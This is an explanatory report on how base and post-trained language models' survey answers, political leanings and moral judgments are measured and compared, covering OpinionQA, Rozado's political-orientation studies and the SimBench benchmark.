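# Measured values and moral judgments of base and post-trained language models

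## What a base model is, what post-training changes, and how values are measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation. In the 2020s, researchers began giving these models opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and choices between outcomes, and comparing their answers with people's. Some want to know whether a model can stand in for human respondents in social science. Others want to know what an AI system favours before anyone lets it act on their behalf. Developers first train a model to predict text. The result is a base model, which they then turn into an assistant through post-training. The two versions can answer the same question quite differently, so findings can depend heavily on which one is tested.

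### Learning to predict text

In pretraining, the first and longest phase, developers split an enormous collection of documents into tokens (words or parts of words). They adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that it assigns high probability to whichever token actually comes next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that this training maximizes:

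$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ of a document, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters.

Because this formula uses a logarithm, pretraining rewards a model for matching the spread of what people write, at least in principle. Suppose 55% of writers continue a given text with "yes" and 45% with "no". A model scores best by assigning probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. If it puts nearly all its probability on "yes", it scores very badly, because 45% of the time its score is the logarithm of a probability close to zero, which is a large negative number. What people write online may still differ from what a random sample of them would tell a pollster.

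Predicting text about people also requires some representation of what people want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda hopes that her former colleague David will recommend her for a job, but David has wanted the same job for months and gives her a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation has to fit what each character believes and wants, but representing David's ambition does not mean the model shares it.

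Recent base models have usually been trained on more than raw human writing. Many developers now add midtraining, a shorter phase with more specialized data, before post-training. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that this data often includes text formatted as instructions and answers. Olmo 3 is a model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose training stages are all open to inspection. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the size of the model, to extend the length of text it can handle. They deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training, but the model that results from these stages is still called a base model.

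### From base model to assistant

Post-training commonly has three stages. Olmo 3's assistant versions and the newer model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) both go through them in the usual order.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The model is still learning to predict the next token, but only the tokens of the answer, not those of the user's instruction, count towards the training signal (*Position*, 2025).

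The next stage is preference optimization. Each prompt has two answers, one marked better, and training shifts probability towards the better one. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on these pairs directly. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) points out that this skips a step needed in the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is training a separate reward model. In that method, people rank several of the model's answers, the reward model is trained to predict the rankings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the classic example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that people preferred models trained this way to much larger base models on instruction-following tasks.

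In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a reward model, but for mathematics, code or exact formatting it is now often a fixed rule that returns pass or fail. Developers do not always use all three stages, so "post-trained" can refer to different procedures. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2 goes from SFT to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks without a reward model, because a program can verify every answer in the training set.

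On questions that divide people, the change in what training rewards may matter as much as the content of the examples. Training that scores one answer at a time doesn't reward a model for giving the minority view 45% of the time when 45% of people hold it.

### Putting one question to both kinds of model

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on questions from 20 sets of human data. In one example, a train will kill five people unless you flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill two. Option A is to flip the switch, and option B is to do nothing.

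The prompt for a base model describes the group whose answers the model should give, presents the question and options, and ends with "Answer" and an open bracket, so that the natural next token is a letter. The researchers then read off the probability of each letter from a single query. These probabilities, such as 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, form the model's response distribution, which is the share of answers, or of probability, that falls on each option. Hu and colleagues checked that the letters take up nearly all the probability, and found a total as high as 0.98 even for a model with half a billion parameters.

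This procedure works less well for an assistant, which may open with "Sure" or decline to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six chat models of the time 414 questions about public issues and compared the option letter to which each model gave the highest probability with the answer it then wrote. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained much, but not all, of the mismatch.

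So researchers get answers from tuned models in other ways. They may ask the same question many times and count the replies, restrict the output so that the model has to name one of the options (forced choice), or let it write freely and classify the text afterwards. They may also ask for the percentages directly, which gives a verbalized distribution. Hu and colleagues do this with tuned models, asking what percentage of "your group" would choose each option. The task they set the base models is slightly different, because a base model fills in the answer sheet itself instead of predicting how a group would answer.

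### Distance and entropy

To compare a model's response distribution $q$ with people's, $p$, many of these studies use total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

The total variation distance between two answer distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose people split 55/45 between flipping the switch and doing nothing, and a model answers "flip" every time, which is 100/0. Each share differs by 0.45, and half the sum of the two differences is 0.45. The model picks the majority answer but is still far from the population's split. A coin toss, which carries no information about people, would have a distance of only 0.05.

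Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, measures how evenly answers are spread over the options. The 55/45 split has an entropy of 0.99, just under the maximum of 1 for two options, while a 90/10 split has 0.47 and a unanimous answer has 0. When questions differ in their number of options, researchers divide each question's entropy by its maximum to get a normalized entropy between 0 and 1. High entropy means that people disagree with each other, but entropy doesn't measure whether a model agrees with the public. A model that answers 45/55 has the same entropy as a public that answers 55/45, even though their majorities favor opposite options.

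Hu and colleagues chose total variation over Kullback–Leibler divergence partly because the latter becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to an answer that some people chose, as in the 100/0 example. But total variation ignores the order of the answers. If everyone strongly agrees with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" is as far off as one that always answers "strongly disagree". For ordered scales, *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match people's.

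### The method can produce the difference

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had models reproduce the opinions of particular groups, such as Democrats or women, and varied the set of questions, the way the prompt steered the model towards the group, and the way the answer came out. The table gives the distances for GPT-4, a leading model of the time, averaged over question sets, groups and ways of steering:

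| How the researchers obtained the distribution | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| The model states percentages | 0.229 |
| The model writes a string of 30 sample answers | 0.278 |
| Researchers read next-token probabilities | 0.550 |
| No model: equal shares for every option | 0.363 |

GPT-4 does clearly better than an uninformed guess when measured by one method, but much worse when measured by its next-token probabilities. Flattening those probabilities with a standard correction reduced the error from 0.550 to 0.273, so most of the error was due to overconfidence.

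Newer studies have found similar results. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The distance from the real answers was 0.46 when the model answered as one imagined respondent after another and its answers were pooled, and 0.22 when it described the whole population in a single reply. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) gives a starker example, about where air travellers go. Llama 3.3 70B named only two airports across 300 separate calls for a single destination, but 35 when asked once for the distribution. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods over 32 million simulated survey answers, and verbalized percentages again matched the distributions in human subgroups best.

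This complicates comparisons between base and post-trained models. If a study reads probabilities from the base model and asks the assistant for percentages, any gap between them mixes the effect of training with the effect of the method. Reading probabilities from both isn't neutral either. Every tuned model that Hu and colleagues tested did far worse this way than with percentages, and in many cases worse than if every answer had been given an equal share. Comparisons among models that all answer by the same method are more reliable. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found verbalized distributions generally more accurate than sampled ones, but the two methods ranked the models in broadly similar order.

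Forced choice has a different problem, which is that it cannot record indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they put first, and allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the replies were one of those two, where a forced-choice test would have recorded a preference.

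### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what a model says it prefers when asked, if its answer has no consequences. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from choices that have consequences for the chooser. The distinction comes from economics, where people's actions often differ from what they say they would do.

Researchers disagree about how to distinguish stated from revealed preferences in language models. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) counts a preference as revealed when the model makes a decision in a concrete, detailed scenario instead of endorsing a general principle, and Mahajan and colleagues use the word in much the same way. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a scenario in which the model controls a trolley is still hypothetical, and that the model is unlikely to believe it really faces the choice. In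 their own experiments, the model picks one of two tasks and then has to do it. Under this stricter definition, an answer to a trolley problem is a stated preference, however vivid the scenario. The stricter definition seems the right one for questions about motives.

### Predicting, reporting, choosing and being moved

If a model answers that it is better to save five lives than two, it may only be predicting what people value, which a good enough table of poll results could also do. Or it may be reporting a preference of its own when asked. We need a different experiment to test whether the model would also choose by that preference when the choice has consequences. We need another to test whether the preference motivates the model, so that it does better work on some other task when that work could save lives.

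A model's stated preferences may not affect the quality of its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the stated choices of seven models to fit rankings of outcomes, which correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told the models that winning a competition with an essay or translation would bring about an outcome ranked either high or low. Blind judges favoured the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

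Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, reach a more favorable conclusion. The models they tested tended to choose the tasks for which they had reported more motivation, and to do better work on them, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.41. The choices are real evidence because the models had to do the tasks they chose. The correlations with quality are weaker evidence because they were calculated across different tasks. A model might give high ratings to the kinds of task it is good at without either causing the other.

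### Why compare the two versions

Comparing base and post-trained models can help show where an assistant's apparent motives come from. Marks and colleagues observe that assistants express frustration or joy, though the researchers know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage this. They suspect it comes from human writing, from which a model learns to produce many characters, including the assistant. If so, traces of human-like motives might already appear in the base model's answers. A preference that appears only after SFT or DPO more likely comes from the examples and ratings that developers supplied.

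But traces in a base model would be hard to interpret. Human text is full of people who fear death and love their children, and an accurate predictor will produce their answers whether or not anything in it favours those outcomes, just as a novelist can write a convincing miser without being one. A preference that the base model and the assistant share could also come from assistant-style text that developers mixed in during midtraining, before post-training began. Olmo 3 is one of the few model families where researchers can check this, because its developers publish the data and the intermediate models from every stage.

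## Opinion surveys: whose answers base and tuned models give

Much of the research on language models' opinions builds on OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) took from Pew Research Center polls. The polls ran between 2017 and 2021 and covered subjects from gun ownership to whether people trust their spouse with money. Between about 2,500 and 10,000 Americans answered each poll. Pew also records details such as respondents' age, income, religion and party, so the researchers could work out how the country as a whole and 60 demographic groups answered.

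The study tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, ranging from 350 million to 178 billion parameters. Four were base models: OpenAI's GPT-3 models ada and davinci, and AI21's j1-grande and j1-jumbo. However, j1-grande may have had some instruction training, as AI21 disclosed too little to rule it out. The other five were post-trained, mostly with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), though OpenAI also used reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003. Newer models have long since replaced all nine, but researchers still use the questions and scoring method.

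### The representativeness score

The researchers read off the probability of each option's letter, leave out the "Refused" option and rescale the rest to add up to 1. They then compare the model's distribution with people's using this formula:

$$\mathcal{A}(D_1,D_2;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{WD}(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

$Q$ is the set of questions, $N$ is the number of options, and WD is the Wasserstein distance, chosen because most of Pew's options are ordered. With the options numbered from 1 to $N$, it is the smallest average number of steps answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, so the score runs from 0 to 1. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

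When $D_2$ is the answer distribution of all respondents, the result is the model's overall representativeness. When $D_2$ is the answer distribution of one group, such as Democrats or widowed people, the result is its representativeness of that group.

Like total variation distance, the formula favors models that spread their answers out. If people split 25/40/20/15 over four options, a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.92, while one that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.75.

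### What the nine models scored

The base models' answers were closer to the American public's than those of most tuned models. When Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, the four base models scored between 0.804 and 0.814 for overall similarity to the public, and OpenAI's four tuned models scored between 0.656 and 0.710. AI21's tuned model scored 0.801, about the same as the base models, so post-training doesn't always reduce similarity. All 60 demographic groups were closer to the country as a whole than any of the nine models was, and most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

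The low score of text-davinci-003 came largely from overconfidence. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of 99%. To test whether it was reproducing the most common view of some particular group, the researchers sharpened each group's answers on contentious topics until nearly all the weight fell on the most popular option. The model's answers came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. A comparison of majority answers alone would have suggested that it represented Democrats very well, but Democrats disagree with each other far more than its answers suggest.

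The researchers also compared the models with each group separately. These are some of the scores for the largest OpenAI base model and for text-davinci-003, with the options in Pew's original order:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Family income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
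| Family income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 |

All four base models were closest to people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's larger tuned models were closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well off. But the base model is closer than text-davinci-003 to every group, including liberals (0.774 against 0.721), so post-training moved the model away from all of them, though less far from liberals than from conservatives. The often-repeated finding that human feedback moves models to the left comes from these results and should be worded with that in mind.

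Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups nearest to the tuned models resemble the people who rated answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT. Those raters were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. The researchers don't claim that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI has not disclosed what data or raters it used for its commercial models.

The researchers steered the models towards 22 groups on 500 divisive questions, for example by telling a model to pretend to be a Democrat. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the target group's, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the groups a model had represented worst remained the worst represented. The models' leanings also varied by topic. For example, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were liberal overall but came closest to conservatives on religion.

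### Whether a base model's answers are opinions

The highest overall score, 0.814, belongs to ada, by far the smallest model at 350 million parameters. It would be surprising if ada represented American public opinion best. The base models also put between 13% and 21% of their probability on "Refused", an option that only 1.5% of respondents chose. A model that spread its probability evenly over five letters would put 20% there.

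The scores also depended on the format of the prompt. On the 500-question subset, showing davinci one example question with its answer raised its score from 0.793 to 0.852. That increase is larger than the gap between any two groups in davinci's column of the table.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested whether such answers depend on the content of the questions at all. They read probabilities in the same way from 43 models, but used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. The questions cover facts such as a person's sex, health insurance, or whether they gave birth in the past year. The true answers are known for about 3.2 million people, and some questions split people much more evenly than others. People divide almost equally between male and female, for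 example, while the great majority have not given birth in the past year.

The base models' answers hardly reflected this difference. Each model's answers had similar entropy from question to question, and larger models had higher entropy whatever the question.

The researchers suspected that the models were responding to the letters. They repeated each question with the answers in every possible order (up to 5,000 orders for the longest lists, and 50 for OpenAI's models, which cost money to query), and measured how much more often a model chose "A" than it would if the letter made no difference:

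$$\text{A-bias}=P(\text{“A”})-\frac{1}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options. All the models, including the tuned ones, had a substantial A-bias, which was particularly strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men.

Averaging over all orders of the answer options removes the effect of the letters. The base models' answers then became almost perfectly even, with a normalized entropy of about 1 for every model size and every question. Suppose a model gives "A" 80% of the time regardless of what "A" stands for. It answers "male" 80% of the time when "male" comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second, which averages to 50%. Because this model ignores the content of the question, it would split evenly on any two-option question, even one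 where the population is far from evenly split.

This offers a simpler explanation of which groups the base models resembled. A model whose answers are close to even will best match the group whose own answers are closest to even. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reexamined Pew's questions and found this pattern. Among the income, ideology and religion groups, people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics gave the most even answers, and these were the groups the base models had seemed to represent. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models had seemed to neglect, had the least even answers in their categories. The same pattern appeared in about 2,300 questions from international surveys covering 60 countries.

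So the group scores of these base models are poor evidence about whose views went into their training data, because the scores mostly measure how much the members of each group disagree with one another.

The case against the tuned models' scores is weaker. When the researchers averaged over answer orders, the tuned models' entropy varied from question to question, so the question's content made some difference. But their answers were not consistently closer to the census than the base models' answers, and only the largest models clearly improved. GPT-4 came closest to the census of all the models tested, yet its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

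Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal and wealthy groups after post-training could also be an artefact of order and labels. The original study by Santurkar and colleagues contains some evidence against this. When they shuffled the options, they used one random order per question, the same for all nine models. Over nearly 1,500 questions, a bias towards the letter "A" should then favour liberal and conservative answers about equally often. Yet text-davinci-003 was still closer to liberals (0.708) than to the very conservative (0.639), a slightly larger gap than before the shuffle. All four base models, given the same shuffled questions, were slightly closer to the very conservative. Some of the leftward shift in OpenAI's tuned models therefore seems real, even if the size of the scores means little.

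The ability to match a letter to its answer improves with scale and training, but a check from October 2026 suggests that newer base models can still have the problem. As a starting point for an experiment on how different kinds of post-training change a model's values, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2). They used OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. The options had numbers instead of letters, and they recorded the option whose number the model rated most likely.

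Every base model chose the first option almost every time. The lowest rate for any model on any of the six question sets was 94.9%, and the rate was exactly 100% in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The researchers concluded that the outputs "cannot be interpreted as value preferences", because nobody had yet trained the models to answer in that format. They left the base models out of their analysis of values.

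This check measures only the top choice, so the probabilities behind it may still have moved a little with the content. It also used a bare question with no description of who was answering, which gives a text predictor very little context. A base model could contain a good deal of information about public opinion and still fail this test. But the result means that a base model's raw answer to a survey question shouldn't count as its opinion until someone has tested whether reordering the options changes it.

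### How incoherent answers come to look moderate

A model that always picks the first option will look centrist once enough of its answers are combined, because some first options are more common on the left and others on the right. On Pew's question about the decline of organized religion, the first option is "very good for society", a view more common on the left. On a question about limiting the number of Chinese students in the United States, the first option is "strongly support", a view more common on the right.

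This matters for the popular claim that base models are politically neutral and post-training makes them left-wing. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and 5 base models. These tests, such as the Political Compass, add up a person's answers to place them on axes such as left to right. Each model took each test ten times. The chat models scored left of centre on nearly every test. The one clear exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of them as centrist. On the Political Compass, where 0 is neutral and negative numbers are left-wing or libertarian, the chat models averaged −3.69 on economic questions and −4.19 on social ones. The base models, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, scored close to the centre throughout.

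Rozado also scored randomly chosen answers, and the result was in the centre too. Most of the base models' results were indistinguishable from this random result.

The reason is how the tests add up answers. A test might have five statements that a left-wing person would agree with and five that a right-wing person would agree with, with each left-wing answer counting −1 and each right-wing answer +1. A test-taker who agrees with everything scores −5 + 5 = 0. One who flips a coin for each statement will also average 0 over many attempts, as will a thoughtful moderate who sees merit in both sides each time. The total doesn't distinguish these three, but their individual answers would.

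Rozado thinks the base models answered incoherently, and their replies are good evidence for this. The models answered in free text, and GPT-3.5 Turbo matched each reply to one of the allowed answers or marked it invalid. It marked 42% of the base models' replies invalid, compared with 11% of the chat models'. Its matching of base-model replies was also doubtful, since Rozado agreed with it on only 56% of the sample he read, compared with 93% for the chat models. The base models' scores also varied more between attempts.

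For contrast, Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the work of a think tank that tries to reconcile left and right, along with synthetic answers in the same spirit. This model, DepolarizingGPT, also scored near the centre, but it seems to have done so by giving moderate answers. Two other versions, each trained on about 30,000 snippets of left-wing or right-wing writing, moved in the expected directions. So post-training can produce political leanings, but Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive on whether it created those in commercial chat models. A lean already present from pretraining could stay hidden until post-training enables the model to answer coherently.

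If the trouble is that base models are bad at taking tests, it makes sense to measure them by having them write. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, did this with 20 chat models and 6 base models, using three methods alongside the tests:

- He had the models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and compared their vocabulary with that of members of Congress. Democrats more often use phrases such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and Republicans "balanced budget" and "southern border".
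- He had GPT-4o mini label the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- He had it rate how positive the models' writing was about 290 politicians, judges and journalists of known political alignment.

The base models were again close to the centre on the tests, even though Rozado had shown them several examples of neutral questions with answers. They leaned mildly left by all three other methods. The chat models leaned further left by every method.

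All three writing methods have weaknesses that could push the result in the same direction. Rozado notes that the phrases Democrats favour, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English, in which case any ordinary writer would look slightly Democratic. He tested the vocabulary method on a million news articles, and its scores agreed well with independent ratings of the outlets' politics (a correlation of 0.80). This shows that the method ranks outlets correctly, but not that a score of zero is politically neutral. The other two methods use GPT-4o mini as the judge. The larger GPT-4o came 17th of 20 in Rozado's ranking from least to most biased, and a judge that leans left might misjudge where the centre is. These problems affect base and chat models alike, so they cast more doubt on the claim that base models lean left than on the claim that chat models lean further left.

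The size of the difference between them is also uncertain because incoherent writing is hard to classify, and the resulting noise pulls a measured lean towards zero. Rozado allows that post-training might be perfectly neutral and only appear to increase the lean because it makes the models easier to measure.

A mild left lean in what these base models write seems more likely than true neutrality, because their training was much closer to writing than to taking tests. Such a lean would be a property of the text they predict, not yet a preference of their own.

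### Survey respondents or training text

If the lean comes from the training text, models' answers should follow that text more closely than public opinion. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An earlier survey had asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each case. In one case, the Court ruled against New York's restrictions on religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 53.6% of respondents sided with the Court, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

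The researchers put each case to eight post-trained models 30 times, using six wordings of the prompt, and recorded how often each model sided with the Court. To measure support for the Court in training text, they searched five large public collections of pretraining documents for keywords from each case. Llama 3 70B then rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted each case's average rating into a probability of support. This gave them a set of 32 numbers for each model, collection and group of people, and they calculated the correlations between these sets.

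The clearest result comes from two versions of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They are the only models in the study trained on exactly the collection that the researchers searched, Dolma. The correlation with Dolma was 0.57 for the version with only SFT and 0.63 for the fully post-trained one, both significantly stronger than the correlations with the public, Democrats, Republicans or the Court. GPT-4o showed the same pattern. OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data, but large collections of web text probably resemble each other, which may explain the result.

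The pattern was less clear in other models. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with a collection similar to its training data and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, but the difference was not statistically significant. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, showed no significant correlation with any of the collections related to its training. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public.

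Even the OLMo result warrants caution. It covers only 32 cases, and correlation ignores distance, so a model whose support for the Court was 20 percentage points too high in every case could still correlate perfectly with the public. A single language model, Llama 3 70B, also rated all the documents. If Llama and OLMo made the same error about a case, such as which side a liberal would take, the documents and OLMo's answers would appear to agree more than they do. On 80 documents, Llama's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, which is decent but leaves room for shared errors.

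Even so, the result fits how pretraining works. The people who write about Supreme Court cases online are not a random sample of the people whom pollsters call, so a model trained on their writing won't necessarily match the poll. The study can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, because all eight models had been through both. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' answers and the political leanings of their post-training data. But post-training without any political content can still change answers to political questions, for instance by teaching a model to commit to a single answer.

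## SimBench: when post-training brings models closer to human answers and when it does not

A model that commits to a single answer will match human answers well on questions where nearly everyone agrees and badly where people are split. So how much post-training seems to help or hurt depends on which questions researchers choose. Hu and colleagues built SimBench from 20 existing human datasets on very different subjects, so it covers both kinds of question.

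Some of the datasets are opinion surveys from Africa, Latin America, Europe and the United States. In others, people choose between two gambling machines, rate how funny a joke is, take a personality test, or decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The respondents come from more than 130 countries. For each question, the researchers calculated the share of people who picked each option, and a model has to predict those shares.

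The main part of the benchmark has 7,167 questions, with at most 500 from any dataset. The group for each question is everyone who took part, such as visitors to a personality-test website. A second part has 6,343 cases from five large surveys and uses narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. A model's overall score averages the two parts.

### The score

The score compares a model with an uninformed guess that gives every option an equal share:

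$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right)$$

$P$ is the distribution of people's answers, $Q$ is the model's, $U$ is the equal split, and TV is total variation distance. Suppose people split 70/30 and a model predicts 60/40. The model's TV from people's answers is 0.1 and the equal split's is 0.2, so the model scores 50. A perfect prediction scores 100 and the equal split scores 0. A model that predicts 100/0 has a TV of 0.3 and scores −50, even though it picks the majority answer.

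This formula divides by zero when people split exactly evenly, so Hu and colleagues instead divide by the average of $\mathrm{TV}(P,U)$ over the whole dataset. An even guess still scores 0 on average, but not on every question. If the dataset's average is 0.3, an even guess scores −33 where people split 90/10 and +83 where they split 55/45. This matters for the benchmark's main result.

### How the 45 models scored

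Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic assistant from early 2025, scored highest, at 40.80. Its average distance from human answers was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for a guess that gives every answer equal probability. The best base model, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, scored 15.90. Ten models scored below zero, and seven of them were post-trained.

Post-training mostly helped large models and hurt small ones:

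| Model and number of parameters | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.84 | −12.04 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.12 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 5.53 | 18.33 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | −0.65 | −1.91 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 15.90 | 18.32 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 2.56 | −21.36 |

The dividing line is somewhere around 10 billion parameters, though the 13-billion OLMo 2 also lost ground, from 13.83 to 9.59.

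Extra reasoning before answering made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with it (39.46), and GPT-4.1 fell from 34.55 to 33.11. General knowledge seems to matter more. Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of academic knowledge and reasoning. This correlation would be expected if SimBench measures how much a model knows about people. In that case, a high score is good evidence that a model can predict human values, but not that it shares them.

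Narrower groups were harder to predict. On the same questions, the leading models lost 9.91 points when the prompt described the group by its religious practice, 4.97 when it gave a political affiliation or ideology, and 1.24 when it gave a gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ more than usual, so the typical loss is probably smaller.

### Two methods, one for each kind of model

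The table's two columns differ in method as well as training. Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities for the answer letters, but asked the post-trained models to give percentages. The post-trained models did far better with percentages than with letter probabilities.

This is a good reason to use percentages if the aim is to get the best forecast from each model. But the measurement method then changes along with the training, and no statistical adjustment can separate their effects. A base model that could state percentages might score higher than it does with letter probabilities. If the researchers had used letter probabilities for both kinds of model, many of the gains in the table would probably have shrunk or become losses.

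Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, made that like-for-like comparison with three pairs of models, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. They used seven datasets, including international opinion surveys and a personality inventory, and measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is also 0 for identical distributions. The post-trained model was further from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons. On the international surveys, for example, Gemma's divergence rose from 0.094 to 0.270. The method favours the base models in one respect, because they put only about half of their probability on valid answers and the researchers rescaled that half to add up to 1.

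These results are compatible because post-training can make a model's own answer less like that of a randomly chosen person, yet leave the model able to predict well, when asked, how people in general would answer. SimBench's scores for post-trained models measure these predictions.

### Human disagreement and the effect of tuning

The central result comes from 13 pairs of base and post-trained models. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by the normalized entropy of people's answers and calculated the average change in score from each base model to its post-trained version. Where people nearly all agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement increased and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which corresponds to a split of roughly 76/24 on a question with two options. Where people were more divided than this, the post-trained models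 did worse than the base models.

The correlation between human entropy and the gain from post-training was −0.942. It is so close to −1 partly because it describes averages over many questions, and individual questions vary much more. In a regression on about 208,000 model-question pairs, the dataset, the model and human entropy together explained 17% of the variation in distance from people. In the same regression, as human answers go from complete agreement to maximum disagreement, a base model's expected distance from people falls by 0.25, while a post-trained model's rises by 0.10.

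However, base models would show some of this pattern even if they had learned nothing about people. An even guess is 0.40 away from a 90/10 split but only 0.05 away from a 55/45 split, so any model that gives near-even answers will score better on questions where people disagree. The base models in SimBench do not score much above an even guess overall, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that older base models' answers to census questions became almost perfectly even once the effect of option order was removed. Dividing by a dataset-wide average does not correct for this, because an even guess still gets high scores on the most divisive questions.

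So the crossover near 0.8 is solid evidence that post-trained models put too much weight on one answer when people are split. It is weaker evidence that base models can accurately predict how people split, because a model could outscore an overconfident one just by spreading probability across the answers.

### Separating the help from the harm

Hu and colleagues then tried to estimate how much of post-training's effect comes from this loss of spread, using a mediation analysis. It consists of two regressions, which both control for human entropy, the dataset and the model family:

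- The first estimates how post-training changes the entropy of a model's answers. It was 0.11 lower in post-trained models.
- The second estimates how the score depends on that entropy and on post-training together. Each extra unit of entropy went with 15.60 more points.

Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, a loss of 1.74 points through lower entropy (the published inputs are rounded). The second regression also gives a direct effect of +6.46 points, the difference between post-trained and base models whose answers have the same entropy. Hu and colleagues think this probably comes from better instruction-following. The total effect is a gain of 4.72 points.

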